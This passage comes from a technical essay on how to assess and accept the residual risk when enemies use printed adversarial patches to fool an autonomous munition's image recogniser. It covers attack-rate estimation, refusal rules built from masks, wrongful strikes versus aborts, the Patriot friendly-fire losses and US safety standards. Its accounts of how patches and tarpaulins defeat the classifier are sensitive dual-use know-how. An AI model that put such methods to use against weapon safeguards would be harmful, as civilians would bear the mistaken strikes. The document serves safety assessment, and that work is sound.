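The munition's enemy can do such research on a recovered recogniser. An enemy who also waits for a suitable view will attack less often and succeed more often, so the decision to wait changes both a and pa. Brown and Cox also show how an estimate can become wrong because the attacker has seen it. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look unlikely to work.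 The attacker therefore always uses the third attack, whatever order the experts chose.

Whether a risk comes from chance or from an opponent's choices also affects how a programme should spend its money. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compared the best ways to divide a limited budget among sites at risk in each case. The defender should concentrate the budget on the sites where it has the most effect when the risk comes from chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an opponent.

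In the earlier munition example, 36% of images in open country and 76% in towns have no certificate, and 95% of encounters are in open country. Suppose the budget allows the programme to cut the uncertified share by ten percentage points in one of the two settings. Spending on open country lowers the average across encounters by 9.5 points, while spending on towns lowers it by only 0.5. But an enemy who can choose the setting will attack in towns, so only spending there reduces what that enemy can achieve. If the programme set its budget using P with a fixed pattern of attacks, it would probably improve the open-country images, which are the wrong ones against such an enemy.

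In 2009, David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out adversarial risk analysis, a method meant to calculate the attack probability instead of requiring it as an input. The defender models the attacker's decision, using probability distributions to represent uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs. A computer draws many possible attackers from those distributions and works out the best choice for each. The defender uses the share that choose to attack as the estimate of the attack probability.

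For the munition, analysts might simulate 1,000 enemies who differ in what they would gain from a mistaken strike, what a sheet costs them, and how well they expect it to work. If 300 of them find patches worthwhile, the estimated chance that the enemy will adopt patches is 30%. When developers reduce pa, the simulated enemies choose again, so the estimate changes with the defence. This meets the National Research Council's objection in principle, but the analysts still have to guess the distributions, and those guesses may be no better founded than a direct guess at the value of a.

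### A probability or a limit

Using 38% as the probability of failure under attack assumes that a patch works on every uncertified image and that the enemy does not choose the view. Both assumptions may be wrong. The testers found working patches for only 140 of the 1,000 images, and an enemy who can choose the view may succeed nearly every time.

If a is 1%, P is 0.24% when only the 140 images are vulnerable, 0.48% when all 380 are, and 1.1% when every attack works. The figure for pn is an upper limit at 95% confidence, not an estimate, so the merged 0.48% combines a statistical limit with the share of images for which a proof failed. It has no confidence level of its own, and it is neither the expected failure rate nor a true worst case.

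Engineers measure reliability against time, for example as the mean time to the next failure. In 1993, Littlewood and several colleagues proposed measuring security similarly, but against the attacker's effort, for example as the mean effort to the next breach. For the munition, pa would then vary with the enemy's effort instead of being a single value. It might be 5% for an enemy who spends a day designing patches and 14% for one who spends a month.

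Such a curve would be more informative than the 38%, but the testers would need to know how much effort the enemy will make and whether their own effort is comparable. Effort also differs from time because once a printed pattern works, the next breach takes almost no effort, whereas a component that has failed once by chance will not necessarily fail sooner the next time.

### One hundred munitions with the same parameters

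A failure probability per encounter does not show whether failures occur together. Suppose a force launches 100 munitions and each encounters a civilian vehicle. The failure probability per encounter is 0.1% if each munition fails independently with that probability, but also if there is a 0.1% chance that all 100 fail and otherwise none do.

| | Independent failures | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
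| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

The expected losses are equal, but a government could probably explain one mistaken strike as an accident, and could not explain 100 that way. Natural failures are closer to the first column because the munitions, although they share the same weaknesses, usually meet different scenes. An enemy with one effective pattern can make all the munitions meet the same scene.

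The merged formula does not show this difference because a, like the doubt about larger patches, can be read in two ways. P is 0.48% whether one lorry in 100 carries a patch or there is a 1% chance that every lorry does. In the second case, however, there is a 1% chance that the force makes about 38 mistaken strikes out of 100.

The expected loss also depends on whether operators can stop the attack. If the force launches the munitions one at a time and operators notice a common failure and stop after five strikes, the expected loss falls from 0.1 to 0.005. Stopping does little to reduce the loss from independent failures, because a second rarely follows the first. If the force launches all the munitions in a single salvo, operators can't stop either kind of failure. An official therefore needs to know how many munitions share the same parameters, how many are in the air at once, and how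 soon someone would notice a mistake, none of which affects P.

Giving different batches different parameters would help if a pattern designed for one failed on the others. Attacks often transfer between models, so the programme would have to test whether the pattern works across batches. Each version would also need its own trials and certificates.

### Weighting robustness by the operational profile

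*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* merges evidence in a way that does not need a. Its authors include two researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They combine robustness tests with the operational profile in four steps:

1. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Images with different true labels are normally some minimum distance apart, so if the cells are small enough, everything in a cell should have the same true label.
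2. They estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i, by fitting a smooth distribution to data from operation.
3. They estimate λᵢ, the share of inputs in cell i that the classifier gets wrong, usually by sampling the cell at random.
4. They weight each cell's failure rate by its probability and add up the results, which gives λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ, with an allowance for the uncertainty in the estimates.

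In a simple demonstration, a classifier sorted points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. It got 1.8% of the test points wrong. The plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%, and the weighted average was 0.49%. The weighted average is higher because errors were most common near the boundary between the two classes, where many of the points lie.

The paper gives an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, but applying its formula to the variance in its table gives about 0.88%. The variance column may actually contain standard deviations, in which case the published limit is right.

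Images have too many cells to examine, so the researchers compress each picture into a few numbers, estimate the profile from those, and test only a random selection of small regions around real pictures. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage, and on a real ground vehicle that reads five kinds of traffic sign. Training the underwater vehicle's detector on attacked images reduced its estimated failure probability, a gain that an accuracy test alone would have missed. On the ground vehicle, the same kind of training cut average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers concluded that it might have made the detector less reliable overall. A robustness test alone could have missed this loss.

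The method makes demanding assumptions. The data must represent actual use, but the researchers concede that training sets often don't, because developers collect similar numbers of examples for every category. The method also assumes that inputs are evenly spread within each cell. For cells without labelled data, it takes the classifier's majority answer as correct, which could hide a region where the classifier is usually wrong.

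Even if all the assumptions hold, λ is an average, not a limit on what an attacker can do. If misclassified inputs fill one billionth of every cell, the estimate is one in a billion, yet an attacker who can find those inputs succeeds in every cell. The researchers prefer the average because every practical system has some acceptable level of risk and almost no model is robust to every alteration of every input. An average is sensible for sensor noise, which isn't aimed at the model's weaknesses.

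Proofs have little effect on this calculation. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values. Suppose a verifier proves that the label cannot change as long as each value moves by no more than half the cell's radius. An attacker limited to changes of that size then cannot succeed. But the proven region fills only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cell, so the proof hardly changes the cell's estimated failure rate.

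The method also gives almost no weight to printed patches, because a lorry with a large patch on its roof is far from any natural picture of a lorry and falls in a cell where the peacetime profile's probability is close to zero. λ could therefore improve the estimate of pn for the munition, but the official would still need separate evidence about pa.

### Separate figures and the break-even share

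The simplest alternative to merging is to report the two results side by side, each with its own conditions.

US safety criteria for nuclear weapons, which date from 1968, provide a precedent. They limit the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its arming signal to 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal environments, such as storage and transport. In abnormal environments, such as fires and crashes, the limit is 1 in a million per accident. Because this second limit is per accident, designers can work to it without predicting how often aircraft crash. The Pentagon's safety standards for nuclear weapon systems also require measures to prevent deliberate unauthorised arming and launch, but set no probability for such acts.

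However, two separate figures don't always settle a choice. Suppose a rival munition fails in 0.3% of natural encounters and has no certificate for 10% of images, which makes it worse in ordinary conditions but better under attack. The two values of P are equal when the enemy attacks about 0.7% of encounters, and the rival is safer above that share. The official then only has to judge whether the true share is above or below 0.7%.

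Another option is to report P over a range of values for a. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst expected loss across such a range is smallest. If a could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the original munition's highest P is 3.9% and the rival's is about 1.3%, so the official should choose the rival. If the range stops at 0.5%, the original munition has the lower highest P. Whoever sets the top of the range can therefore decide the result, and should have to justify where they set it.

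A break-even calculation starts from the failure rate that the official will tolerate. If L is that limit, the merged figure reaches it when

a = (L − pn) / (pa − pn)

For a limit of 0.5%, the answer depends on what the official assumes about attacks.

| Assumption about attacks | pa | Break-even value of a |
|---|---|---|
| Patches work only on the 140 images where the testers found one | 14% | 2.9% |
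| Patches work on all 380 images without a certificate | 38% | 1.1% |
| The enemy chooses the view and always succeeds | 100% | 0.4% |

On the middle assumption, the official can ask intelligence analysts whether the enemy is likely to put patches on more than about one in 95 of the civilian vehicles the munition encounters. Analysts can answer that more easily than they can estimate the exact share. Ezell and colleagues similarly found that experts can more easily compare the likelihood of two attacks than give an absolute probability for either. If the analysts think the share could be 5%, the munition is over the limit on all three assumptions, so nobody has to settle which assumption is right.

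Using the break-even share still means assuming that the enemy's attack rate will not change in response to the munition. The analysts should therefore estimate the rate for an enemy who already knows that patches work, as well as for the enemy in their latest photographs. An estimate based on the photographs might be well below 1.1% on the day the munition enters service and well above it a month later.

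## Wrongful engagement and wrongful abort

An enemy can cause a wrongful engagement by putting a printed sheet on a civilian lorry so that the munition strikes it. A printed sheet on a tank can instead cause a wrongful abort, in which the weapon does not begin, or breaks off, a lawful attack that its operators intended. The merged failure probability counted only mistaken strikes on civilian vehicles, so it left out wrongful aborts.

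### One success rate for two outcomes

Researchers often summarise attacks on a model with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the output the attacker wanted. Suppose a red team attacks each of two munitions 200 times, placing sheets on lorries in 100 attacks and on tanks in the other 100.

| | Munition A | Munition B |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries struck | 2 | 38 |
| Tanks spared | 38 | 2 |
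| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% |

A buyer who sees only the 20% can't tell that munition B strikes lorries nineteen times as often as munition A. The red team's choice of vehicles also affects the figure. With 50 sheets on lorries and 150 on tanks, munition A would score 29% and munition B 11%, so B would look safer even though it kills more lorry drivers.

### What Directive 3000.09 says about each outcome

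The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covered only force "resulting in damage". The 2023 text drops that condition, so a munition that dives at a school bus and misses still counts as an unintended engagement. Testers should therefore count decisions to attack rather than hits. A strike on a plywood tank arguably counts too, even though only the munition is lost.

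The directive has no term for a wrongful abort. Its definition of failure is broad enough to include one, but its explanation of minimising failures mentions only unintended engagements. Programmes must reduce these to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but don't have to reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Wrongful aborts therefore matter only indirectly, when there are so many that the weapon can't do its job.

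The Department of Defense also requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match the operators' intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. The provision doesn't mention doubtful labels, but a programme could make agreement between labels one of the constraints.

### A refusal rule built from masks

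Certified detection, which guarantees a warning rather than a correct label, is one way to write such a constraint. Suppose the munition's recogniser labels the whole picture, then labels it again under each of 36 blank masks, placed so that wherever a patch within the bound appears, at least one mask hides it. The munition may strike only if every label is "armoured target"; otherwise it aborts.

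For a civilian lorry, testers apply the masks one at a time to a clean picture. If the recogniser labels the picture "civilian" under all 36, no patch within the bound can cause a strike. The mask that hides the patch leaves a picture the testers have already checked, and its "civilian" label blocks the strike. Ruling out a strike is easier than guaranteeing the right label, so more pictures qualify. In this example, 900 of the 1,000 civilian pictures do, compared with 620 before.

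The same rule makes it easier for the enemy to protect its tanks. A patch on a lorry has to produce the label "armoured target" under every mask, including the one that hides it, but a patch on a tank only has to change the label under one mask. The enemy may not need a copy of the recogniser, because a tarpaulin over the turret could be enough. The masking proof can't rule out a changed label, because the patch remains visible under most masks.

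Refusals also happen when nobody attacks. A mask may cover the turret or, at long range, the whole vehicle, leaving little or none of the target visible to the recogniser. Suppose the munition refuses 30% of genuine targets for such reasons.

The table compares the outcomes when munitions meet 1,000 civilian lorries and 1,000 tanks. It assumes that the natural error rate on lorries is at its 0.1% limit, that a patch works on every lorry picture that lacks a certificate, and that, without the rule, the recogniser never misses an unaltered tank. A patch on a tank prevents a strike 50% of the time without the rule and 90% with it.

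| Share of vehicles with a patch | Wrongful engagements, no rule | Wrongful engagements, with rule | Wrongful aborts, no rule | Wrongful aborts, with rule | Extra aborts per wrongful engagement avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 300 | None avoided |
| 1% | 4.8 | 2.0 | 5 | 306 | 108 |
| 10% | 38.9 | 10.9 | 50 | 360 | 11 |

The rule makes a force give up about 300 strikes on tanks whatever the enemy does, but its benefit depends almost entirely on how often the enemy uses patches. The force could leave the rule off until patches appear, but the drivers of the first lorries to carry them would then have no protection.

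The 3,000 clean trials still support the limit on natural errors, because the rule can only remove strikes that the recogniser would otherwise have caused. They no longer support it if the munition circles back for a second look after a refusal. If the two looks were independent, the munition would refuse only 9% of tanks both times, but a civilian vehicle could face twice as many chances of a mistake, which could raise the limit to 0.2%. The looks probably aren't independent, since the tank has the same shape and paint each time, so the munition would probably refuse more than 9% of tanks both times.

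### Referring a refusal to an operator

An operator who sees the picture would probably recognise a lorry under a printed sheet, and might also approve many of the 300 attacks on tanks that the rule blocks. But the enemy may jam the link. The munition also acts on labels only between 300 and 60 metres from the vehicle, a distance it covers in 4.8 seconds at 50 metres a second, so it would usually have to pull out of its dive and circle while the operator decides.

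Operators can also receive too many requests. If 100 munitions in one salvo each meet a tank, about 30 of them send requests at nearly the same time, and an enemy can raise that number by using tarpaulins. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air-defence automation, much of it for the US Army. He argues that people are very poor at supervising automated weapons because they must stay alert through long quiet periods and then understand a situation quickly enough to intervene.

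Future operators may be less involved before a request arrives. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### The case for a stricter limit on wrongful engagement

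The argument for tolerating more aborts in exchange for fewer wrongful engagements has four premises:

1. Nobody can reverse a death, whereas after an abort the tank is still there for another weapon to attack.
2. The victims of a wrongful engagement usually had no say in the risk, whereas an abort mainly costs the side that chose the weapon.
3. Commanders can make up for a known abort rate by sending more munitions, but sending more munitions adds to the number of wrongful engagements.
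4. A refusal rule lowers one rate by raising the other, so the buyer can't minimise both.

These premises support a stricter limit for the munition, but they don't determine how much stricter. Somebody still has to decide whether avoiding one mistaken strike justifies 108 extra aborts.

The first premise fails in ship and missile defence, where the target of an aborted attack may kill the people the weapon was protecting. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 30 sailors on average, while a mistaken shot kills two friendly aircrew. Firing then minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the radar track is a missile exceeds 2 in 32, or about 6%. Requiring near certainty before firing would cause far more deaths than it prevented.

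US policy makes some allowance for this. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review if they strike only materiel and defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against time-critical or saturation attacks. These weapons must still go through testing. A September 28, 2026 memorandum also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It concerns the approval of systems, not individual shots, but the reasoning is similar.

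Ship defence still needs a limit on wrongful engagements, though it can be looser than the munition's. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how a US warship destroyed a friendly jet and nearly hit another, and attributes this to many problems, some systemic.

Repeated aborts can also defeat a force, which weakens the third premise. If 40 munitions a week each meet an unaltered tank, the refusal rule leaves 28 strikes. If the enemy covers every tank and raises the refusal rate to 90%, only four strikes remain, and the force would need 280 munitions to get back to 28. A force without those munitions may lose ground, or it may use artillery instead, which could kill more civilians than the recogniser's mistakes would have. This objection doesn't reverse the ranking for the munition, but the buyer also needs a limit on aborts.

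Operators might also switch off a rule that refuses too often. If half the units did so, the worst-case strike rate on lorries with patches would be 24% instead of 10%. A weaker rule that allowed a 20% strike rate but refused fewer tanks would be safer if every unit left it on. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, so the munition may well have such a switch. Testers should therefore measure the munition's performance with the rule off as well as on. Removing the switch might not solve the problem, because units could leave the munition in the depot.

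### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system faced the same trade-off in Iraq in 2003, although no enemy was trying to deceive it and its software used written criteria instead of a learned classifier. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of independent advisers to the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

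Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The two losses amount to a rate of about 0.005% per sortie, one-twentieth of the limit in the munition's reliability claim. The rate per radar observation was even lower, since Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A limit that sounds strict can be too loose when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles.

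The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The descending Tornado met these criteria, and its identification transponder did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

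The British inquiry called for tighter criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. These would have made a mistake like this less likely, but might have missed a missile nobody knew Iraq had.

US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew complied with the rules, but listed the rules themselves and training among the contributory factors. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

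After the Tornado loss, Hawley writes, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but launchers that are ready in automatic mode fire without a further order. A missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 loss (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

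The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively made Patriot unusable. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned how many deaths the restriction might have caused.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions. It also cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes, so the case is better evidence for the existence of the trade-off than for the size of any one setting's contribution.

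### Separate limits in both claims

The directive sets no numerical limit for either outcome. The Department of Defense's under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A programme that did not want to wait for those thresholds could set four limits of its own, such as these for the munition with its refusal rule.

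| | Wrongful engagement | Wrongful abort |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability claim | Below 0.1% of civilian vehicles, at 95% confidence | Below 35% of tanks, at 95% confidence |
| Bounded-adversary claim | For at least 88% of civilian pictures, at 95% confidence, no patch within the bound causes a strike | A red team with stated access and effort prevents strikes on at most 50% of tanks |

Testing the looser limit on natural aborts takes 300 independent trials with no more than 90 refusals, compared with 3,000 trials without a wrongful engagement for the stricter limit. The 88% follows from 900 certificates on 1,000 randomly sampled pictures, and a buyer would probably want a much higher figure.

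The limit on aborts under attack has to rest on a search for attacks, because the masking proof doesn't cover it. The claim that the system meets this limit needs its own description of the attacker. If the permitted alterations include printed patches but not tarpaulins, the claim leaves out what may be the enemy's cheapest way to cause an abort.

All four tests must use the same refusal rule and allow the same number of looks at each vehicle, just as FIDO's tests use a single matching threshold.

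The munition meets the first three limits but fails the fourth, because patches prevent strikes on 90% of tanks. If every tank carries a patch, a commander needs an average of ten munitions per strike, compared with about 1.4 against unaltered tanks. The patches don't make the munition more dangerous to lorry drivers.

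## Who accepts the residual adversarial risk

Testing leaves the munition with known weaknesses, and somebody has to decide whether to field it anyway. The risk that remains after a programme has done what it can is called residual risk. Under US rules, a named official must accept this risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it. Engineers wrote those rules mainly for accidents, so the rules fit the munition's natural errors better than errors an enemy provokes. The figures here are for the munition without its refusal rule.

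### How MIL-STD-882E rates a risk

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard usually known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition appears to be the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which adds an amendment called Change 1.

The standard defines a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a causal factor is a mechanism that triggers the hazard. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the possible mishap.

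A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost \$10 million or more. It is Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least \$1 million. It is Marginal if it could cause lost working days or cost at least \$100,000, and Negligible if it is less severe than that. The matrix gives a risk level for each combination of severity and probability.

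| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

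The ranges come from an optional appendix. Under the standard, numerical data are preferable, but a programme uses verbal descriptions where there are none. It can also get approval for a tailored matrix. A further level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot bring a hazard to that level.

The risk level determines who must accept the risk. Under the Department of Defense's acquisition instructions, the component acquisition executive, who heads purchasing for a military service, accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, accepts Serious risks, and the individual programme's manager accepts Medium and Low ones. This allocation comes from an older instruction, but *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), which has since taken over the systems-engineering rules, appears to keep it. *Department of Defense Joint System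 Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) explains that Change 1 refers readers to the 5000 series of instructions in general.

For Serious and High risks, a user representative of equivalent rank must formally concur. The 2012 text relies on the JCIDS requirements process to designate that representative, but the department began dismantling JCIDS in 2025, so a programme may now have to establish who fills the role.

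The standard sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. It defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation, which can include a High risk.

### Where the reliability result falls

A mistaken strike could kill a lorry driver, so its severity is Catastrophic. The 3,000 clean trials support an error rate below 0.1% per civilian vehicle. If every error leads to a strike, the probability of a mistaken strike is just inside the Remote level. The risk is then Serious, and a program executive officer can accept it.

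That rating depends on counting per vehicle, which the standard neither requires nor forbids. Its verbal descriptions refer to the life of one item or to a whole fleet. The appendix allows other measures of exposure, including missile firings, flight hours and years of service, and the programme must document the numerical definitions it uses. Suppose each munition encounters ten civilian vehicles before it finds a target, and the force owns 1,000 munitions.

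| Exposure | Upper limit from the trials | Probability level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One civilian vehicle | Just under 0.1% | Remote | Serious |
| The life of one munition | Just under 1% | Occasional | High |
| The whole stock | About 10 mistaken strikes, so at least one is almost certain | Frequent | High |

The same test result therefore goes to a different official depending on the denominator. For a weapon that flies once, the life of one munition seems the fairest denominator, because it corresponds to a decision a commander makes.

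The matrix also does not account for statistical confidence. At 99% confidence, the same 3,000 trials support an upper limit of 0.15% per vehicle. That rate is classed as Occasional, which makes the risk High even with the most favourable denominator. To reach Improbable at 95% confidence, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

### Attack as a cause of a mishap

One way to include adversarial attacks in the risk matrix is to treat them as causal factors. The hazard is that the recogniser can label a civilian vehicle as an armoured target, and either fog or an adversary's printed patch can trigger it.

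The word "unintentional" in the definition of a mishap causes a difficulty, because the enemy who put the patch on the lorry may have intended the driver to die. On a literal reading, that death was intentional and falls outside the standard. A supplier would have a reason to prefer this reading, since it removes the munition's worst results from the safety record.

The definition of a mishap is better read as referring to what the weapon's operators intended, which would match the autonomy directive's definition of an unintended engagement. Change 1 supports this reading because it adds a definition of civilian harm that covers civilian casualties from military operations during hostilities, whether or not anyone intended them. However, Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap, so the literal reading is still possible.

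The operators' reading needs a limit, because a pilot doesn't intend an enemy missile to shoot down the aircraft either, and counting that as a mishap would turn all of combat into a safety problem. A workable limit is to count only cases in which the force's own weapon does the harm. Strikes on patched lorries and plywood decoys would both count, though losing a \$50,000 munition is Negligible and can never rate above Medium. A wrongful abort would usually fall outside the matrix, which is another reason to set separate limits for aborts.

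An enemy-induced strike also needs a probability level. If strikes are counted per civilian vehicle, the level depends on how often the enemy attacks. If patches work on all 380 images without a certificate, the strikes they cause stay within the Remote level only while fewer than about one civilian vehicle in 380 carries a patch. Where nobody has an estimate, assessors use the standard's verbal descriptions instead, and an assessor could choose "unlikely, but possible" simply because no patches have appeared yet.

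Rating hazards separately can also hide a High risk. Suppose the programme lists natural errors and enemy-induced errors as two hazards, each with a probability just under 0.1%. Each risk is rated Serious. Their combined probability is almost 0.2%, which would make the risk High, but the record does not show the total, so the acquisition executive never has to sign.

The programme can avoid guessing the attack rate by redefining the exposure as a civilian vehicle that already carries a patch within the bound. The failure rate is then 14% to 38%, or higher if the enemy chooses the view. All of these rates count as Frequent, so the risk is High and the acquisition executive has to decide whether to accept it.

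Under this choice, any failure rate of 0.1% or more with a Catastrophic outcome is rated High, so a recogniser that fails in 0.2% of attacks gets the same rating as one that fails in 38%. Published certificates for patches of about this size cover roughly 60% of images, and certificates alone would have to cover more than 99.9% to lower the risk to Serious. The official therefore needs the failure rate as well as the rating.

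### The standard's method for software

MIL-STD-882E has a second method that doesn't start from a failure probability. It calls the probability of failure of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and says that historical data can't supply it. The programme instead combines severity with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware. The result is a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. For a Catastrophic mishap, the upper part of the scale works like this:

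| What the software controls | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| It acts alone, and nobody can safely intervene | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| It acts alone, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene | 1 | The same |
| Someone or something else must complete the command, with redundant safeguards | 2 | The same, without the code analysis |
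| It informs an operator, who doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |

The munition's index is 1 because it acts on its own label during a dive that lasts a few seconds. Adding an abort button would not change the index. Requiring an operator to approve each strike could raise it to 2 if the safeguards are redundant, but the programme could then skip only the code analysis.

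This method suits adversarial risk because the required work does not depend on how often the enemy attacks. If a programme leaves index 1 tasks unspecified or incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept the High risk. The optional guidance also counts insufficient evidence as a risk, so a supplier does not benefit from failing to look for evidence.

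The tasks rely on engineers being able to learn what software does by reading its code. An analyst could approve every line of the recogniser's code without learning how it responds to adversarial patches. The appendix suggests tests of out-of-bounds inputs and failure modes but not of adversarial inputs, so a programme could complete the listed work without testing any patches. The contract should therefore include certificates and red-team attacks among the index 1 tasks and state the adversary bound for each.

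The method also postpones the judgement about risk, because somebody still has to rate the risk from the 140 working patches after the testers find them. For the munition, the software method is the better guide to what work the programme must do, and the matrix, with attack as a causal factor, determines who is responsible for accepting the resulting risk.

### Four approvals and no joint signature

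Safety is only one of the approvals a weapon needs. At least three other processes examine part of the adversarial risk.

| Process | Who decides or reports | What it covers for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety risk acceptance | Programme manager, program executive officer or acquisition executive | Natural errors, and patches if the programme lists attack as a cause |
| Cybersecurity authorisation | An authorising official | Break-ins to the munition's computer and theft of its parameters |
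| Operational and live-fire testing | Operational test agencies and the Pentagon's director of operational testing | Random trials and evasion tests |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Whether the weapon meets the directive, including tests of possible enemy action |

Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from an Army safety office, shows system safety, cybersecurity and threats (under survivability) as traditionally separate lanes. A printed patch falls into all three because it is a threat that exploits software and causes a safety failure.

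Suppose the munition's manager lists only natural errors, counted per vehicle, and the program executive officer accepts a Serious risk with a limit of 0.1%. The authorising official approves the computer because the supplier has encrypted the parameters and secured the radio link. The test report describes the 140 working patches, and the senior reviewers confirm that the testers tried patches. Each may have done their job properly, but nobody has accepted a failure rate of up to 38% under attack.

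The senior reviewers come closest to seeing the full risk, because the directive defines failure to include both natural causes and enemy action. But they check whether a weapon meets a list of requirements, and the directive doesn't require them to accept a stated residual risk. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The acquisition executive is a better candidate to accept the risk. MIL-STD-882E already requires formal acceptance, the users' concurrence, and a new acceptance if experience shows the risk to be higher than first thought. But the file reaches this official only if the programme has rated the risk High, and the programme can avoid that rating by leaving the enemy out of the assessment or by splitting the hazard into smaller ones.

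Mutuel's office recommends system-theoretic process analysis, which starts from losses and unsafe commands instead of broken parts. For the munition, analysts would start with the unsafe command, "strike while the vehicle is civilian", and list every scenario that could produce it. The method could help with the omission because fog, a patch and a confused operator would all appear in the same analysis, but it does not specify who accepts the remaining risk.

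The commander who launches the munition also accepts a risk. Mutuel says the Army is moving from separate materiel and operational risks towards a composite of both, with the commands that receive an AI system responsible for monitoring it. Until that happens, a commander could approve the munition for use in a town without seeing the result for patches.

The case against giving one official the whole decision is that separate reviewers are harder to pressure and few acquisition executives can judge a certificate. Keeping the specialist reviews and requiring one official to sign for their combined result would answer most of this objection.

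Britain has moved towards a single point of responsibility. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), has defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee their use of AI. Such an officer could notice that the safety and security reviews had both missed the patches. But the post covers an organisation's AI as a whole, so it doesn't by itself determine who accepts the residual risk of one weapon.

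### An acceptance statement with both claims

The acquisition executive's acceptance of the munition might read as follows. The wording is illustrative, like the munition's figures.

1. This acceptance covers one version of the recogniser's parameters, without the refusal rule, in the terrain and traffic described in the operational profile.
2. In natural conditions, the recogniser mistakes fewer than 0.1% of civilian vehicles for armoured targets, at 95% confidence. Over the life of a munition that meets ten such vehicles, the chance of a mistaken strike is below 1%.
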